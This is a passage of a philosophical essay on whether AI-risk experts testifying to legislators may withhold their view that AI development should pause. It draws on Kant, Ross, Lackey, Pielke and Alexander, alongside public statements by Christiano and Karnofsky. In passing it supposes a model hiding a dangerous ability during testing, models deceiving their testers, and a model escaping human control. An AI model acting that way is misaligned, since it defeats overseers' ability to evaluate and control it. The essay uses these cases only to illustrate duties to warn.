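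Mahon's *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006) defends Kant's distinction between lying and reticence against von Herbert. Mahon argues that lying is necessarily deceptive but reticence is not, because one can let someone remain ignorant of something without deceiving them. He thinks this form of reticence may be permissible.

Langton and Mahon disagree less than they seem to. Langton's plan works only if Dora is mistaken about what the cake is for, not merely ignorant of a private matter. If Langton had only kept quiet about her opinion of Otto's politics, she would not have been using Dora, and her argument gives no reason to condemn that silence. Mahon says only that reticence is not always deceptive, so he could still condemn the silence about the dinner. They still disagree about whether a lie differs in principle from a silence that deceives just as well. For Petra, this disagreement matters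 only if a member works with her because he doesn't realise that she wants a pause. He is then in Dora's position, having agreed to help an adviser who, as far as he knows, wants only transparency.

Langton also points out that Kant recognised a duty not to tell some truths. Kant condemned spreading facts that damage other people's honour, and thought we should often keep our judgements of their faults to ourselves. Simon could therefore wrong his colleagues by telling the journalist that they are vain and easily frightened, even if they are. But that duty doesn't give him a reason to hide his own estimate of the risk, which he can state without discussing anyone's character.

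In the end Langton defends Herbert. She borrows an idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that we should normally live by Kant's ideal of a community in which everyone treats everyone as an end. When we face evil, Korsgaard argues, the ideal becomes a goal to work towards, so we may lie to the murderer. Langton extends the idea to a society that valued women according to their virginity. If Herbert told the truth, the man would see her as used goods, so she was permitted to deceive him and may even have had a duty to.

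Langton's argument may not extend to Petra, even if politics is also a corrupt setting that punishes candour, as she might argue. Herbert risked being treated as an object with a price, whereas Petra risks having a committee give her advice less weight. The members may be unfair to her, but deciding how much weight to give a witness is part of their job, and she would take that decision away from them by deceiving them.

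### Why the duty not to deceive may be looser

Lying and deceiving are distinct in practice as well as in theory. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) repeats Talleyrand's quip that Cardinal Mazarin deceived but never lied, whereas Prince Metternich always lied but never deceived anyone. Kant's absolute ban is on lying, which is what Metternich did. Mahon argued in a 2003 paper that the ban is narrower than people commonly suppose, and that Kant distinguished lies from other ways of deceiving with words.

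There is a good reason to treat lying differently from leaving people with false beliefs. Anyone can obey a ban on lying, because it is always possible not to say the false thing. But whether other people form false beliefs depends partly on what they infer, and they can infer the wrong thing from silence, a true statement or even a refusal to answer.

Augustine noticed that refusing to answer can reveal the truth. He told of a bishop, Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers and told them that he would neither lie nor betray him. But if they had asked whether the man was in a particular house, refusing to answer would have suggested that he was. Augustine recommended saying instead, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." A refusal can also mislead. A witness before a committee might oppose a pause but decline to discuss it because she finds the subject tiresome.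 If the committee has learned that people who decline usually favour a pause, it will wrongly conclude that she does too. A strict duty never to leave anyone with a false belief would forbid her refusal and so force her to disclose a view that Kant's ban on lying allows her to keep private.

So the duty not to deceive has to leave some latitude about how far one must go to prevent misunderstandings, but this does not imply that people may deliberately cause them. In notes from Kant's lectures on ethics, which Sorensen and Proops quote, he permits an evasive answer to get rid of someone who is trying to extract the truth. But he warns that if we declare that we are expressing our views, the other person may infer something from the evasion, "and then I have deceived him". (Mahon cautions that Kant lectured from another author's textbooks, so the notes may not always give his own position.)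 Petra might properly use a vague remark to get rid of a nosy neighbour. But she has come to the hearing to give her views, so the members will take a vague remark as one of them.

### Two maxims

Kant's universal-law test distinguishes more exactly between kinds of silence. It applies to a person's maxim, the principle on which they act, which includes what they do, when and for what purpose. One tests a maxim by imagining that everybody acts on it as if by a law of nature, and considering whether one could still achieve one's purpose by acting on it. Kant's standard example is borrowing money on a promise one does not mean to keep. If everyone in need of money did that, nobody would believe such promises, so making one would not get the borrower a loan. Kant thinks that acting on a maxim that cannot even be conceived as a universal law violates a strict duty.

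If everybody followed the maxim "I will keep my view to myself when stating it would cause me trouble," listeners would learn very little from anyone's silence, since it could hide almost any opinion. But an expert who kept quiet to avoid a quarrel at work would still avoid it, because he never needed listeners to draw any conclusion from his silence. The maxim would therefore still serve its purpose, although the public would be badly informed, which is a serious objection.

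An expert who favours a pause might adopt the maxim "I will stay silent so that people take me for a moderate", meaning someone who doesn't want anything so drastic. This works only if people presume that experts with drastic views tend to state them. Suppose that 50 of 100 experts favour a pause and 40 of those say so, while the 50 who don't favour one never mention the subject. Of the 60 silent experts, 10 favour a pause, so a listener can reasonably put the chance that a silent expert favours one at only one in six. If all 50 supporters keep quiet in order to look moderate, everyone is silent and the chance is one in two, which is what the listener would have assumed without noticing the silence. The supporters have then destroyed the presumption they were relying on, so their maxim fails in the same way as the false promise.

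Simon's version would be "I will stay silent so that people take me for someone who fears extinction." This works only if people presume that anyone who loses that fear will say so or leave the organisation. If everyone who lost that fear stayed and kept quiet, his funders could no longer infer anything about his opinions from where he works.

People can easily cheat on this test by describing their aims in a flattering way. Petra, for example, could say that she is only avoiding a bad consequence. But she is trying to look moderate if that consequence is the members taking her for an extremist, and if her plan would fail once they realised that they don't know her view.

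The test also condemns some innocent plans, such as shopping on Monday mornings because the shops are empty, which wouldn't work if everybody did it. Failing the test therefore can't be all that is wrong with posing as a moderate. By Langton's argument, Petra's pose is also wrong because it works only while the committee doesn't know about it. The shopper could tell everyone in town about the plan without spoiling it, provided they prefer to shop at other times.

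### A duty to warn, with latitude

Even when a maxim could be a universal law without contradiction, Kant also asked whether we could rationally will it to be one. He imagined a comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone. A world of such people could exist, but the man could not rationally will it, because he will need help himself at some point. Kant concluded that we have an imperfect duty to help others. We must make their welfare one of our ends, but we have latitude in how and when we pursue it.

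The same reasoning supports a duty of candour. Everyone has plans that an unseen danger could ruin, and nobody can investigate every danger. So nobody can rationally will a world in which people who see a danger always keep it to themselves when speaking would disadvantage them. Wright (2019) makes a related Kantian argument for truthfulness, that we can't make choices in the robust way freedom requires unless we can rationally trust certain sources of expert knowledge. Even trustworthy experts are of limited use to the public if they never volunteer information.

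A legislative committee has asked for advice because it can act, so the objection that some people would rather not be warned applies poorly to it. The objection is more plausible when people can do nothing about the danger, and it may hold for a patient with an untreatable disease.

Simon has this duty too, because the duty is to help people judge grave matters accurately, and alarming them is only one way to do that. People who wrongly believe that AI will probably kill everyone may change careers, give away their savings or support laws that delay useful medicines, and they would want somebody to tell them that the fear was unfounded.

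In a passage from *What Is Enlightenment?* that Sorensen and Proops quote, Kant writes that a clergyman must teach his church's creed in the pulpit, but as a scholar he is free, and "even called upon", to tell the public his carefully examined thoughts about its errors. Kant doesn't say that the scholar must do so on every occasion. Such a duty would make his own conduct towards the king hard to excuse.

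When the danger is extinction, an imperfect duty to speak may leave little latitude, because imperfect duties can become very demanding in particular circumstances. I may normally choose which strangers to help, but if a child is drowning in front of me and nobody else is near, I have very little choice. By analogy, if only one expert knew that a model was about to escape human control, that expert would have to say so at once.

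Petra's position is different because thousands of people have already signed statements about the danger. The committee can easily learn that some researchers want development to stop, though not that she is one of them. Her testimony would add one more judgement to the dispute, which is worth something, particularly to members who trust her, but the committee doesn't depend on her for the warning. But she can't make it her general policy to leave the warning to others, because if every expert did that, nobody would give it.

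It seems to follow that she may choose when and how to speak but may not put it off indefinitely. She could publish an essay, brief the members privately or answer a survey under her own name. She could let this hearing pass because the subject is a transparency bill. The greater and more imminent she thinks the danger is, the harder it becomes to justify waiting for a better moment. An expert who expects catastrophe within five years but plans to speak only after she retires in twenty has not really adopted warning others as an end.

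### Ross's competing duties

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, thought that no single principle could settle such cases. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several prima facie duties, each of which binds us unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Four of them bear on Petra: fidelity, reparation, non-injury and beneficence.

Fidelity covers promises, including implicit ones. In a passage Mahon quotes, Ross counts among these "the implicit undertaking not to tell lies" that comes with entering a conversation. This clearly counts against Petra telling the committee that she opposes a pause. Whether fidelity requires more of her depends on what she undertook by agreeing to testify. Guenin argues in *Intellectual honesty* that a person who engages a listener's trust takes on moral demands of completeness as well as truthfulness. If he is right, Petra owes the members reasonably complete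 answers to their questions, though not necessarily information they don't ask for. Promises can also favour silence, for instance if she has agreed to keep something confidential.

Reparation is the duty to make up for wrongs one has done. Petra may have none to repair, but suppose she once told a newspaper that a pause was unnecessary, knowing she didn't believe it. Unlike a colleague who merely shares her opinions, she would then have a reason to correct the record. Simon may have more to repair. If he wrote fundraising appeals about extinction after he had stopped believing their claims, he owes the donors a correction, however much good the money is doing.

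Non-injury is the duty not to harm others, and Ross considered it weightier than the duty to do them good. It usually has little bearing on silence, because a researcher who says nothing about a danger that somebody else created has failed to prevent harm but has not normally inflicted it. She does inflict harm if she endorses a reassurance she thinks is false and people expose themselves to danger because of it. Speaking can also injure people if it reveals a colleague's private opinions along with her own.

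Beneficence supports either choice. Petra could do good by warning the committee or by helping the bill to pass, but she cannot measure either effect.

On my tentative weighing, beneficence gives Petra no clear answer. Non-injury adds little as long as she gives nobody false reassurance, and she has no past wrong to repair. That leaves fidelity, which allows her to say nothing about a pause unless someone asks. If a member asks what she thinks, fidelity gives her a strong reason either to tell him or to decline openly, and a doubtful gain for the bill does not outweigh it. She would need a much more certain benefit to justify misleading him.

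Marcus Singer objected that treating lies as broken promises only moves the problem. Promises can conflict with one another, so the claim that breaking a promise is always wrong is even less plausible than the claim that lying is always wrong. Ross could accept this, since none of his duties is absolute. But he gives no method for weighing those duties, which is a greater difficulty for Petra. She has to judge the weights herself, and her judgment could be biased because one of the answers would spare her an unpleasant afternoon.

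### Alexander's search for the bars

A firm rule would remove that temptation. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander examines which rules are firm and why. He begins with people who want to do as much good as possible but accept some deontological bars, rules they may not break even when doing so seems likely to do good. His clearest example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin who expects good results may be wrong. Even if he is right, far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, so the only stable arrangement is for everybody to refrain, including the few who would have been right.

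He tries three formulas:

- *Act as if your maxim would become a general law.* This rules out assassination, but it also seems to tell Ukraine to abolish its army. If every country did so there would be no more wars, but if Ukraine did it alone the result would be disastrous.
- *Don't be the first to defect from a generally functioning norm.* Ukraine can now keep its army, because other countries have theirs. But it is hard to say when a norm has stopped functioning, and people who want to break it will always find signs that it has. The formula also permits too much. Alexander thinks he should not exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog, although nobody could claim that a norm against mild online misinformation is working.
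- *Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down in such a way that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects.* This is the version he settles on. Ukraine may keep its army because its enemies would keep theirs. Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers who do so aren't defecting against him in particular, and he isn't doomed to lose if he stays honest.

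He sees that the last formula is still vague. If blogging honestly lost him 10% of his subscriptions, he wouldn't think that entitled him to start exaggerating, but he can't say what percentage would, or whether any would.

The word "universalized" makes Alexander's formula sound more Kantian than it is. Kant asks whether a maxim would still be possible if everyone adopted it, and whether one could will that everyone adopt it, while Alexander asks whether the results would be bad. Alexander also allows an exemption when other people misbehave, which Kant would not allow for lying.

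Alexander wants the formula for a dispute within the AI safety movement. Some members support the AI companies they consider least irresponsible, while others campaign for a pause or a ban, and each side worries that the other is acting unethically. He finds that any norm against supporting AI companies has broken down, since tens of thousands of people work for them, and that supporters would not be betraying anyone else who is holding back. But he admits that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the others. He also finds that a norm against mass politics hardly exists, but he still thinks it would be bad for a pause movement to become as unscrupulous as the worst existing movements. He suggests that it might be required to behave no worse than average, or no worse than its opponents. He concludes that neither side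 is currently violating a norm.

His discussion leaves out what the people concerned believe. Hardly anyone would object to supporting a company that used AI to help animals, so the supposed bar applies because the company may cause a catastrophe. But supporters of a frontier lab often deny that it will, or think their support makes a catastrophe less likely. Duty-based theories usually judge people partly by what they intend, so a bar should refer to the beliefs of the person acting. Someone who helps a company they expect to cause extinction may be violating a duty, while someone who helps it because they wrongly think it is safe has made a mistake about AI. If we condemned both alike because of what the company goes on to do, we would be judging them by results rather than by duty.

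This doesn't let people excuse themselves by denying that a rule applies to them. A supporter who believes the company will probably kill everyone can violate the prohibition without believing it exists. People can also be at fault for how they formed a belief, for instance if they avoided reading anything that might challenge it, but then they should be accused of carelessness or wilful blindness.

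### Does any bar on silence survive?

Alexander does not discuss silence, but his formula can be applied to it. The simplest rule to test is "Never withhold your considered view on a grave public matter." If every expert withheld theirs, the public would have to decide about AI without those views, which would clearly be bad. Petra might claim the exemption because she would be candid while some opponents of the bill hid their wish for no regulation at all. But in the invented figures used earlier, candour cut the bill's chances from 40% to 30%, a real loss but closer to Alexander's lost subscriptions than to disarming in front of an invading army. The formula therefore seems to require her to speak.

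A defender of reticence would say that result is too strong, and I think there is good reason to agree. How bad a universal practice would be depends on how broadly we describe it. The public would be helpless if experts withheld everything from everyone, but it would lose very little if they kept to the subject at hearings about something else and stated their views elsewhere.

The other reason is that a duty to speak works poorly as an absolute requirement. A person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by refraining from the forbidden acts, but duties to speak compete for time and attention and can conflict with promises of confidentiality. An expert may have considered views on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, and nobody could be absolutely required to volunteer all of them at every opportunity. Candour fits much better as an imperfect duty, though a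 professional role may make part of it stricter.

A narrower rule works better: "Don't stay silent to keep people believing something false that you are relying on." Petra can always obey it by correcting the belief or giving up the advantage it brings her. The rule matches the test for deceptive silence, and it forbids both what Langton does to Dora and posing as a moderate. If everyone broke it, committees could never trust an adviser's apparent moderation.

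Kant's approach and Alexander's differ on whether this rule has exceptions. Alexander's treatment of misinformation suggests that the norm still binds Petra even though politicians often let voters misread them, because an honest witness can succeed despite other people's bad habits. But his formula would release her if no side could ever win without concealing its aims. A Kantian who accepts Langton's argument would answer that the member she is deceiving still can't agree to what she is doing with him, however badly her opponents behave.

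The rule also has to take into account what the silent person believes. Petra breaks it only if she thinks the members have misread her and relies on that misreading. Critics who expect extinction can't accuse Simon of concealing a mortal danger, since he doesn't believe there is one. If he is wrong about the danger, they should argue with him about AI.

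## When does an expert have a duty to speak?

Petra can obey a rule against relying on other people's mistakes and still never tell anyone in public that she wants a pause. Kant's imperfect duty of candour requires her to speak at some point but lets her choose when. She would be obliged to speak at this hearing only if she had a more specific reason, such as a danger the committee doesn't know about, someone else's false claim, her profession's rules, or her role as an adviser.

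### The duty to warn

In *The Duty to Object*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) gives the example of someone who says that the gun in their hand isn't loaded, when only you know that it is. You plainly have to speak up. The case meets the four conditions on which a duty to warn usually depends: the possible harm is serious, you know something the others don't, a warning could help, and giving it isn't an unreasonable burden. The duty weakens as any of these conditions fails. If everybody in the room already knows that the gun is loaded, for example, nobody has to announce it.

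Petra believes the harm is as serious as any could be. It may well not happen, but an engineer who put the chance of a bridge collapsing at 5% would still have to warn the people driving over it. Simon could prevent smaller but real harm from needless alarm and badly aimed laws.

Special knowledge is harder to establish. The person who knows about the gun has a fact that settles the question, whereas Petra can only add another judgement to a dispute. It would be different if she had seen a model hide a dangerous ability during an unpublished test, because few other people could then warn the committee.

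So many people have already warned about AI that one more warning may not help. In the 2025 LessWrong thread on whether safety researchers should take a public stance, a researcher at a frontier lab argued that some people say the AI race is madness, others say it isn't, and a few more names would not change that. The researcher also doubted that even fifty lab employees, out of thousands, would call for a stop. An opponent answered that twelve respected people inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say, though both were guessing from their own experience.

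An expert may have a duty to speak even when many others have already given warnings. Lackey suggests that the more a belief resists evidence, the more objections it takes to correct it, so a twentieth warning may be worth giving if the first nineteen had no effect. Earlier warnings may also have left out something the expert could add. Legislators couldn't learn from the 2023 extinction statement, for example, how many of its signatories would rather stop AI development. Petra has little duty to repeat that statement's warning, but she has a better reason to say that she wants a pause.

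An expert has to weigh what they might lose by speaking against the harm they believe is at stake. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that everybody will die can't justify staying silent to avoid an awkward conversation. A researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on their job has a better excuse. So does someone who might lose their job for speaking about a much smaller harm.

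### The duty to object

Unlike a duty to warn, which arises from a danger, a duty to object arises from something another person has said. Lackey defines an objection as an assertion added to a conversation to correct the record. Objectors needn't expect to persuade anyone, and may only want others to note their dissent. She thinks the duty has a moral source, because false claims can ruin careers or send innocent people to prison, and an epistemic one, which concerns knowledge and belief. If you know that a colleague's data are wrong and don't tell her, she can fairly be angry with you even if nothing practical depends on the data.

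Lackey compares objecting to falsehoods to giving to charity, an imperfect duty that depends on how much one has and on what others give. She doesn't ask people to object to every falsehood they come across, which nobody could do. If somebody at a party gets a restaurant's closing time wrong and a friend corrects them, you needn't add anything. Your duty is stronger if the falsehood is more harmful and everyone else keeps quiet. It is also stronger for people with authority, credibility and secure jobs, because others listen to them and they have less to lose. A tenured professor who hears a colleague make a sexist remark may therefore have a stronger duty to object than a junior member of the department.

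On this account, the duty belongs to the group, and its members have unequal shares that change with what the others do. Lackey rejects the philosopher Liam Murphy's view that people need only do the share they would have if everyone did theirs. Suppose two adults pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one adult saves a child while the other just watches. On Murphy's view, the rescuer could let the second child drown, even if saving her would be easy. Likewise, an expert who corrects one falsehood can't claim to have done enough if nobody else will correct the next.

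Experts can normally choose which mistakes to correct and where, but sometimes they have to correct one on the spot. Lackey's example is a scientist at a conference who hears another participant speak hopefully about a cancer treatment that the scientist has tried for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. Petra would be in much the same position if another witness told the committee that no serious researcher wants a pause. She knows that this is false, the members may rely on it, and they invited her because they trust her judgement. If the witness beside her corrects it first, her duty is weaker. Simon would have the same duty if he sat on a panel where somebody claimed that everyone who studies AI expects it to kill us.

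But a duty to correct a false claim doesn't always require experts to reveal their own views. Petra could point out, without giving her own view, that prominent researchers signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. She would have to give it only if the members wouldn't believe the correction otherwise.

Lackey also gives experts a reason to object selectively, since people stop listening to someone who objects to everything or always raises the same subject. That excuses Petra if she ignores a careless remark about AI at dinner, but it is a weak reason to stay silent at the hearing, where her objection would carry more weight than almost anywhere else.

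### Does silence count as agreement?

Another reason to object, according to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, is that other people may otherwise think we agree. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) sets out his argument, which starts from Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. Goldberg holds that people in a conversation are entitled to expect that anyone who stays visibly silent after an assertion has not rejected it. If Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", Burcu's silence lets Charly carry on as if they agreed. The expectation is only a default, and it lapses if, for instance, the listener is part of a huge crowd, politeness requires silence, objecting would be burdensome, or the matter is trivial.

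Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that such exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. People keep quiet because they are shy, tired, powerless, worried about a sick relative, or saving their objections for something more important, and listeners usually can't tell which. The chapter *Silence Misinterpreted* defends the default of treating silence as acceptance, partly because it helps to explain what is wrong with silencing people. Presumably, others will take silenced people to accept what they could not safely reject. Klieber thinks silence can communicate dissent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies, so we have to work out its meaning case by case.

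Even if Goldberg is right, his principle covers little of the debate about AI. A debate among millions of people isn't a conversation in his sense, so an expert who ignores a newspaper column hasn't thereby accepted its claims. At a hearing, witnesses normally speak in turn, so the members can't infer much from Petra's silence unless the chair has asked whether anyone disagrees.

Klieber also distinguishes saying nothing from speaking but leaving something out, as Petra would with her half-statement. The duty Lackey proposes doesn't depend on these points, because she bases it on the harm false beliefs do, not on what listeners may infer from silence.

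### What professional codes require

Some experts have accepted explicit duties by joining a professional body. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 2018) gives computing professionals an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and says they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. Members of the engineering association IEEE agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also agree to improve society's understanding of emerging technologies, including intelligent systems.

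These clauses mainly cover dangers that a professional has found, such as a model that fails a safety test. They fit less well when an expert has concluded that a whole industry should stop. In a case at the Online Ethics Center, an engineer called Doe learns of a hearing, and the question is whether he must report his findings to a public authority. Under the code cited there, engineers must notify the proper authority of "any observed conditions which endanger public safety and health", so Doe seems to have a duty to report. Unlike Doe's findings, Petra's fear is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

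The codes also tend to direct warnings first to the people who can act on them. Hoke (2014) quotes a Texas rule under which engineers first notify the parties involved and take further steps if the risk to the public remains unresolved. The American engineers' society NSPE advised that an engineer who believes in good faith that a product endangers consumers should tell the appropriate government agency. A legislative committee considering an AI bill is surely an appropriate audience too. Petra therefore couldn't use these rules to justify keeping a specific danger from the committee, though a promise of confidentiality might complicate matters.

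One clause in ACM's code is closer to Petra's situation. It gives computing professionals a "special responsibility to provide objective, credible evaluations and testimony", which they owe to the public, among others. The code also requires extraordinary care over risks in machine learning. So if Petra testifies about the risks, she has to describe them honestly, but the clause doesn't mention her political preferences.

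Alarmed and sceptical experts have the same duties here. ACM warns that "capricious or misguided" reporting of risks can itself be harmful, and IEEE members promise to be honest and realistic in their estimates. Petra may not inflate her estimate to get attention, nor may Simon inflate his to please his funders. But a philosopher who writes about AI risk may belong to neither body and so have made no such promise.

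### Advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies how scientists advise governments, distinguishes four roles that scientists can play. In his illustration, retold in American Scientist, a visitor from out of town wants advice on where to eat. A pure scientist describes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers whatever questions the visitor asks. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while an honest broker provides information on all the restaurants.

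Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes issue advocates as people who want to narrow the choices, often to a single option. He considers such advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. According to the summary of an earlier book of his, he worries about advocacy by stealth, when scientists push a policy while describing themselves as pure scientists. According to The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, he thinks all four of the roles he describes for scientists are important in a healthy society, provided that scientists are open about which one they occupy.

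Petra may therefore go to the hearing to advocate for the transparency bill, if she makes clear that she is there as an advocate. If she instead offers to explain the members' options, she has to include a pause, with its likely drawbacks and benefits, because leaving it out would narrow their choice while she claimed to be widening it. Simon would have to include it too, although he thinks a pause is pointless.

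An honest broker doesn't have to say which option she prefers, and may have good reason not to. The choice depends partly on values, such as how much medical progress to give up to reduce a risk, and the committee's members have to answer to voters for those values. However, according to The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, an honest broker has no stake or stated interest in the outcome. Petra has a strong preference, and keeping quiet about it won't make her neutral. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* observes that honest brokers are more often organisations than people. A committee can get something similar by calling several witnesses who disagree, but it needs to know their views to choose them.

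The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a related conflict in *Discover* magazine in 1989. As scientists, he and his colleagues owed the public the whole truth, including doubts and caveats, but they also wanted to prevent a disaster. For that they needed public support, which tempted them to offer frightening scenarios and play down their doubts. He thought each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

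Schneider risked overstating the evidence and Petra risks understating it, but in both cases the expert adjusts the evidence to get a result. The adviser's role counts against this, because a committee can't weigh advice properly if witnesses have adjusted it to steer the vote. The role is less helpful in deciding what to include. A witness with ten minutes has to leave out most of what she knows, and Schneider said that no formula could resolve the conflict between being honest and being effective.

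### Does knowing the danger qualify anyone to choose the remedy?

A toxicologist who discovers that a solvent causes cancer may not know whether a ban would work. That depends on what factories would use instead, how easily people could smuggle the solvent, and who would inspect the factories. AI researchers have the same difficulty with a pause. They may understand how training can go wrong without knowing whether China would keep a treaty or whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

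In the LessWrong thread, one commenter agreed that people should clearly state that they think there is a catastrophic risk, but disagreed that they should do the same for their view that the world should pause. A defender of the original post conceded that experts shouldn't claim more authority on whether to pause than they have, but argued that they could still say that an international ban would be a great improvement on the race and that they would support one if somebody proposed it. The defender had also heard from a source they trusted that some politicians, when told that many experts fear extinction, ask whether those experts support stopping or just want more money for their own work. Another participant had heard from several elected officials who found it telling that people at the labs don't ask for everyone to be shut down.

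These reports are second-hand, but the politicians' question is sensible, because a warning alone is compatible with almost any policy. The defender pointed out that "there are catastrophic risks" can mean "so fund my research", "so put me in charge" or "so we must beat our less careful rivals". An expert who gives only the warning leaves others to choose among these meanings.

The thread also supports the commenter who wanted experts to describe the risk and stop there, because three people in it took the risk seriously but disagreed about a pause, over hardware, timing and politics. One, a lab employee, called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of disaster in the next few decades tiny. This person opposed a pause, partly because computing power would accumulate in the meantime and developers could use it all at once when the pause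 ended. Another was about 70% confident that a moratorium lasting decades would improve matters, but was much more pessimistic about one that did not cover improvements in hardware and algorithms. A third had signed the 2023 pause letter but now thought it premature, because a later pause could make use of AI systems that help with safety research.

Engineering codes seem to favour caution. ASABE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, for example, allows engineers to perform services only in their areas of competence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement on questions outside one's field. Trespassing is dangerous partly because audiences don't notice when an expert leaves their field. A legislator who has just heard Petra explain how models deceive their testers may give her opinion of arms control treaties the same weight, without any reason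 to.

However, if only experts on a pause could recommend or reject one, nearly everybody would have to stay silent. The question involves machine learning, chip manufacturing, economics and diplomacy, and hardly anyone has mastered all of them. A diplomat who declares a pause unworkable may know as little about AI as Petra does about treaties. Legislators have to decide anyway, and they will get advice from whoever offers it, including people with a financial interest in the answer.

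A better response to the danger of trespassing is for experts to say where their expertise ends. Petra can tell the committee that she has studied how AI systems fail for ten years but has only read about arms control, and then give her opinion of both. The members can then discount her opinion of arms control. Advocacy might still reduce their trust in her science, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments. But limited expertise by itself is a reason for her to qualify her opinion of a pause, and it doesn't justify pretending she has no opinion.

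### The risk, the ranking and the policy

The two sides in the thread were partly arguing about different things. An expert on AI risk can disclose three separate opinions:

- *The estimate of risk:* how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and why.
- *The ranking of outcomes:* which future would be better if each were available, such as an enforced international pause or the present race.
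- *The recommended policy:* what a particular government should do now.

Petra and Simon disagree about whether humanity is in danger and whether a pause would be better than the race, but both recommend the transparency bill. If they testified together and gave only that recommendation, nobody would learn that they disagree about the danger.

The duty to warn mainly supports disclosing one's estimate of the risk, because people can learn from it that they may be in danger. Professional codes also support disclosing the estimate, at least when it rests on evidence about actual systems, as does the adviser's role when a hearing concerns those risks. Technical experts have more authority on this estimate than on their other opinions, although they have to admit that nobody can measure the chance of extinction.

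Ranking the options takes less knowledge of politics than recommending one. One lab employee in the thread wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seems really bad, and wished that people could coordinate to avoid it. Another participant noted that someone who opposed every government ban could agree with this. But a ranking isn't purely technical, because the expert has to weigh the danger against the benefits of AI and against whatever power a government would need to enforce a halt. The professional codes don't require experts to disclose a ranking, and the duty to object requires at most a correction if somebody misreports what experts want. The strongest ground for disclosing one is the adviser's role, when a member asks what would be best or whether the bill is the witness's first choice.

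None of the four grounds generally obliges an expert to volunteer a recommended policy. People can know about a danger without hearing which remedy the expert prefers, and experts are most likely to be out of their depth on remedies. An expert who chooses to recommend something has a duty to tell the audience that they are acting as an advocate. If a member asks Petra whether the legislature should pursue a pause, she can answer that she would welcome one but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

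An expert can't always keep the three opinions apart, because giving one may mislead people about the others. Lackey describes a similar problem in which a witness knows that two murder suspects are both innocent. If the witness clears only the first, the police may conclude that the second is guilty. Suppose Petra tells the committee that there is a 15% chance of human extinction and then recommends a bill that makes companies publish their testing policies. The members may well conclude that she thinks the bill is an adequate response to that risk. She had no general duty to volunteer her ranking, but after giving those two opinions she should tell them that she doesn't think the bill is enough.

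## May an expert stay silent in order to keep influence?

Petra accepts that the committee would like to know whether she wants a pause. She keeps quiet because she thinks telling them would reduce her influence on the bill and so make the public less safe.

### The case for saving one's influence

Her argument is that saying she wants an enforced international pause would gain her almost nothing, because nobody can get one this year. It would also put her credibility at risk, because legislators have little time and decide quickly which witnesses to take seriously. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that AI safety has very little political capital, and that calling for a pause lets people "comfortably ignore your other opinions". Opponents of the bill could also use her words against it, since "Even their own expert wants to shut the industry down" is easier to remember than anything she can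 say about testing policies.

An early warning can also weaken a later one. Suppose Petra puts the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%. If she is right, there is still a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens in that time, and many people will then remember her as wrong. They may not listen when she comes back with better evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, had a similar fear about a government halting large training runs but not the production of chips or the search for better algorithms. If the government then lifted the halt because people felt that its advocates had raised a false alarm, AI might advance much faster than it would have without any pause.

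Listeners may also mistake an opinion for support of a campaign. The protest group PauseAI wants even relatively careful companies to stop AI development unilaterally, which many safety researchers oppose. If a researcher says she would like a pause, people may assume she supports the group's whole programme.

None of this is obviously cowardly, and Simon could make the same argument. If he says in public that extinction from AI is far-fetched, he may lose his say over how his organisation spends its money, and colleagues who are more alarmed may spend it worse.

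### Stating a preference without campaigning for it

The argument conflates saying that one wants a pause with campaigning for one. In October 2023, at about the time Leahy and Alfour were calling his silence the loudest, Paul Christiano said he wanted a pause but did not campaign for it. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he recommended that companies adopt scaling policies and that governments regulate them. He also wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause, covering some computing hardware as well as AI models, would reduce the risk further. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause at once.

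He didn't make such a pause his main demand because he thought it would be hard to arrange and have major downsides, and he didn't want it to be "the only option on the table". He added that a pause in the West alone, while factories kept making better chips, might not reduce the risk, because developers could catch up quickly afterwards and some work would move to countries with laxer rules. He thought that very good scaling policies, backed by international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold. But he conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction.

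Karnofsky was blunter, writing around the same time that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now, possibly for decades. He also considered more likely kinds of pause. He thought a moratorium passed by the US legislature with broad public support would probably be good, even before other countries joined. He thought one based on executive orders would be bad, because the next president would probably cancel them. He had not decided whether to campaign for any of this. He published his preference because people had asked, and because he worried that they might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

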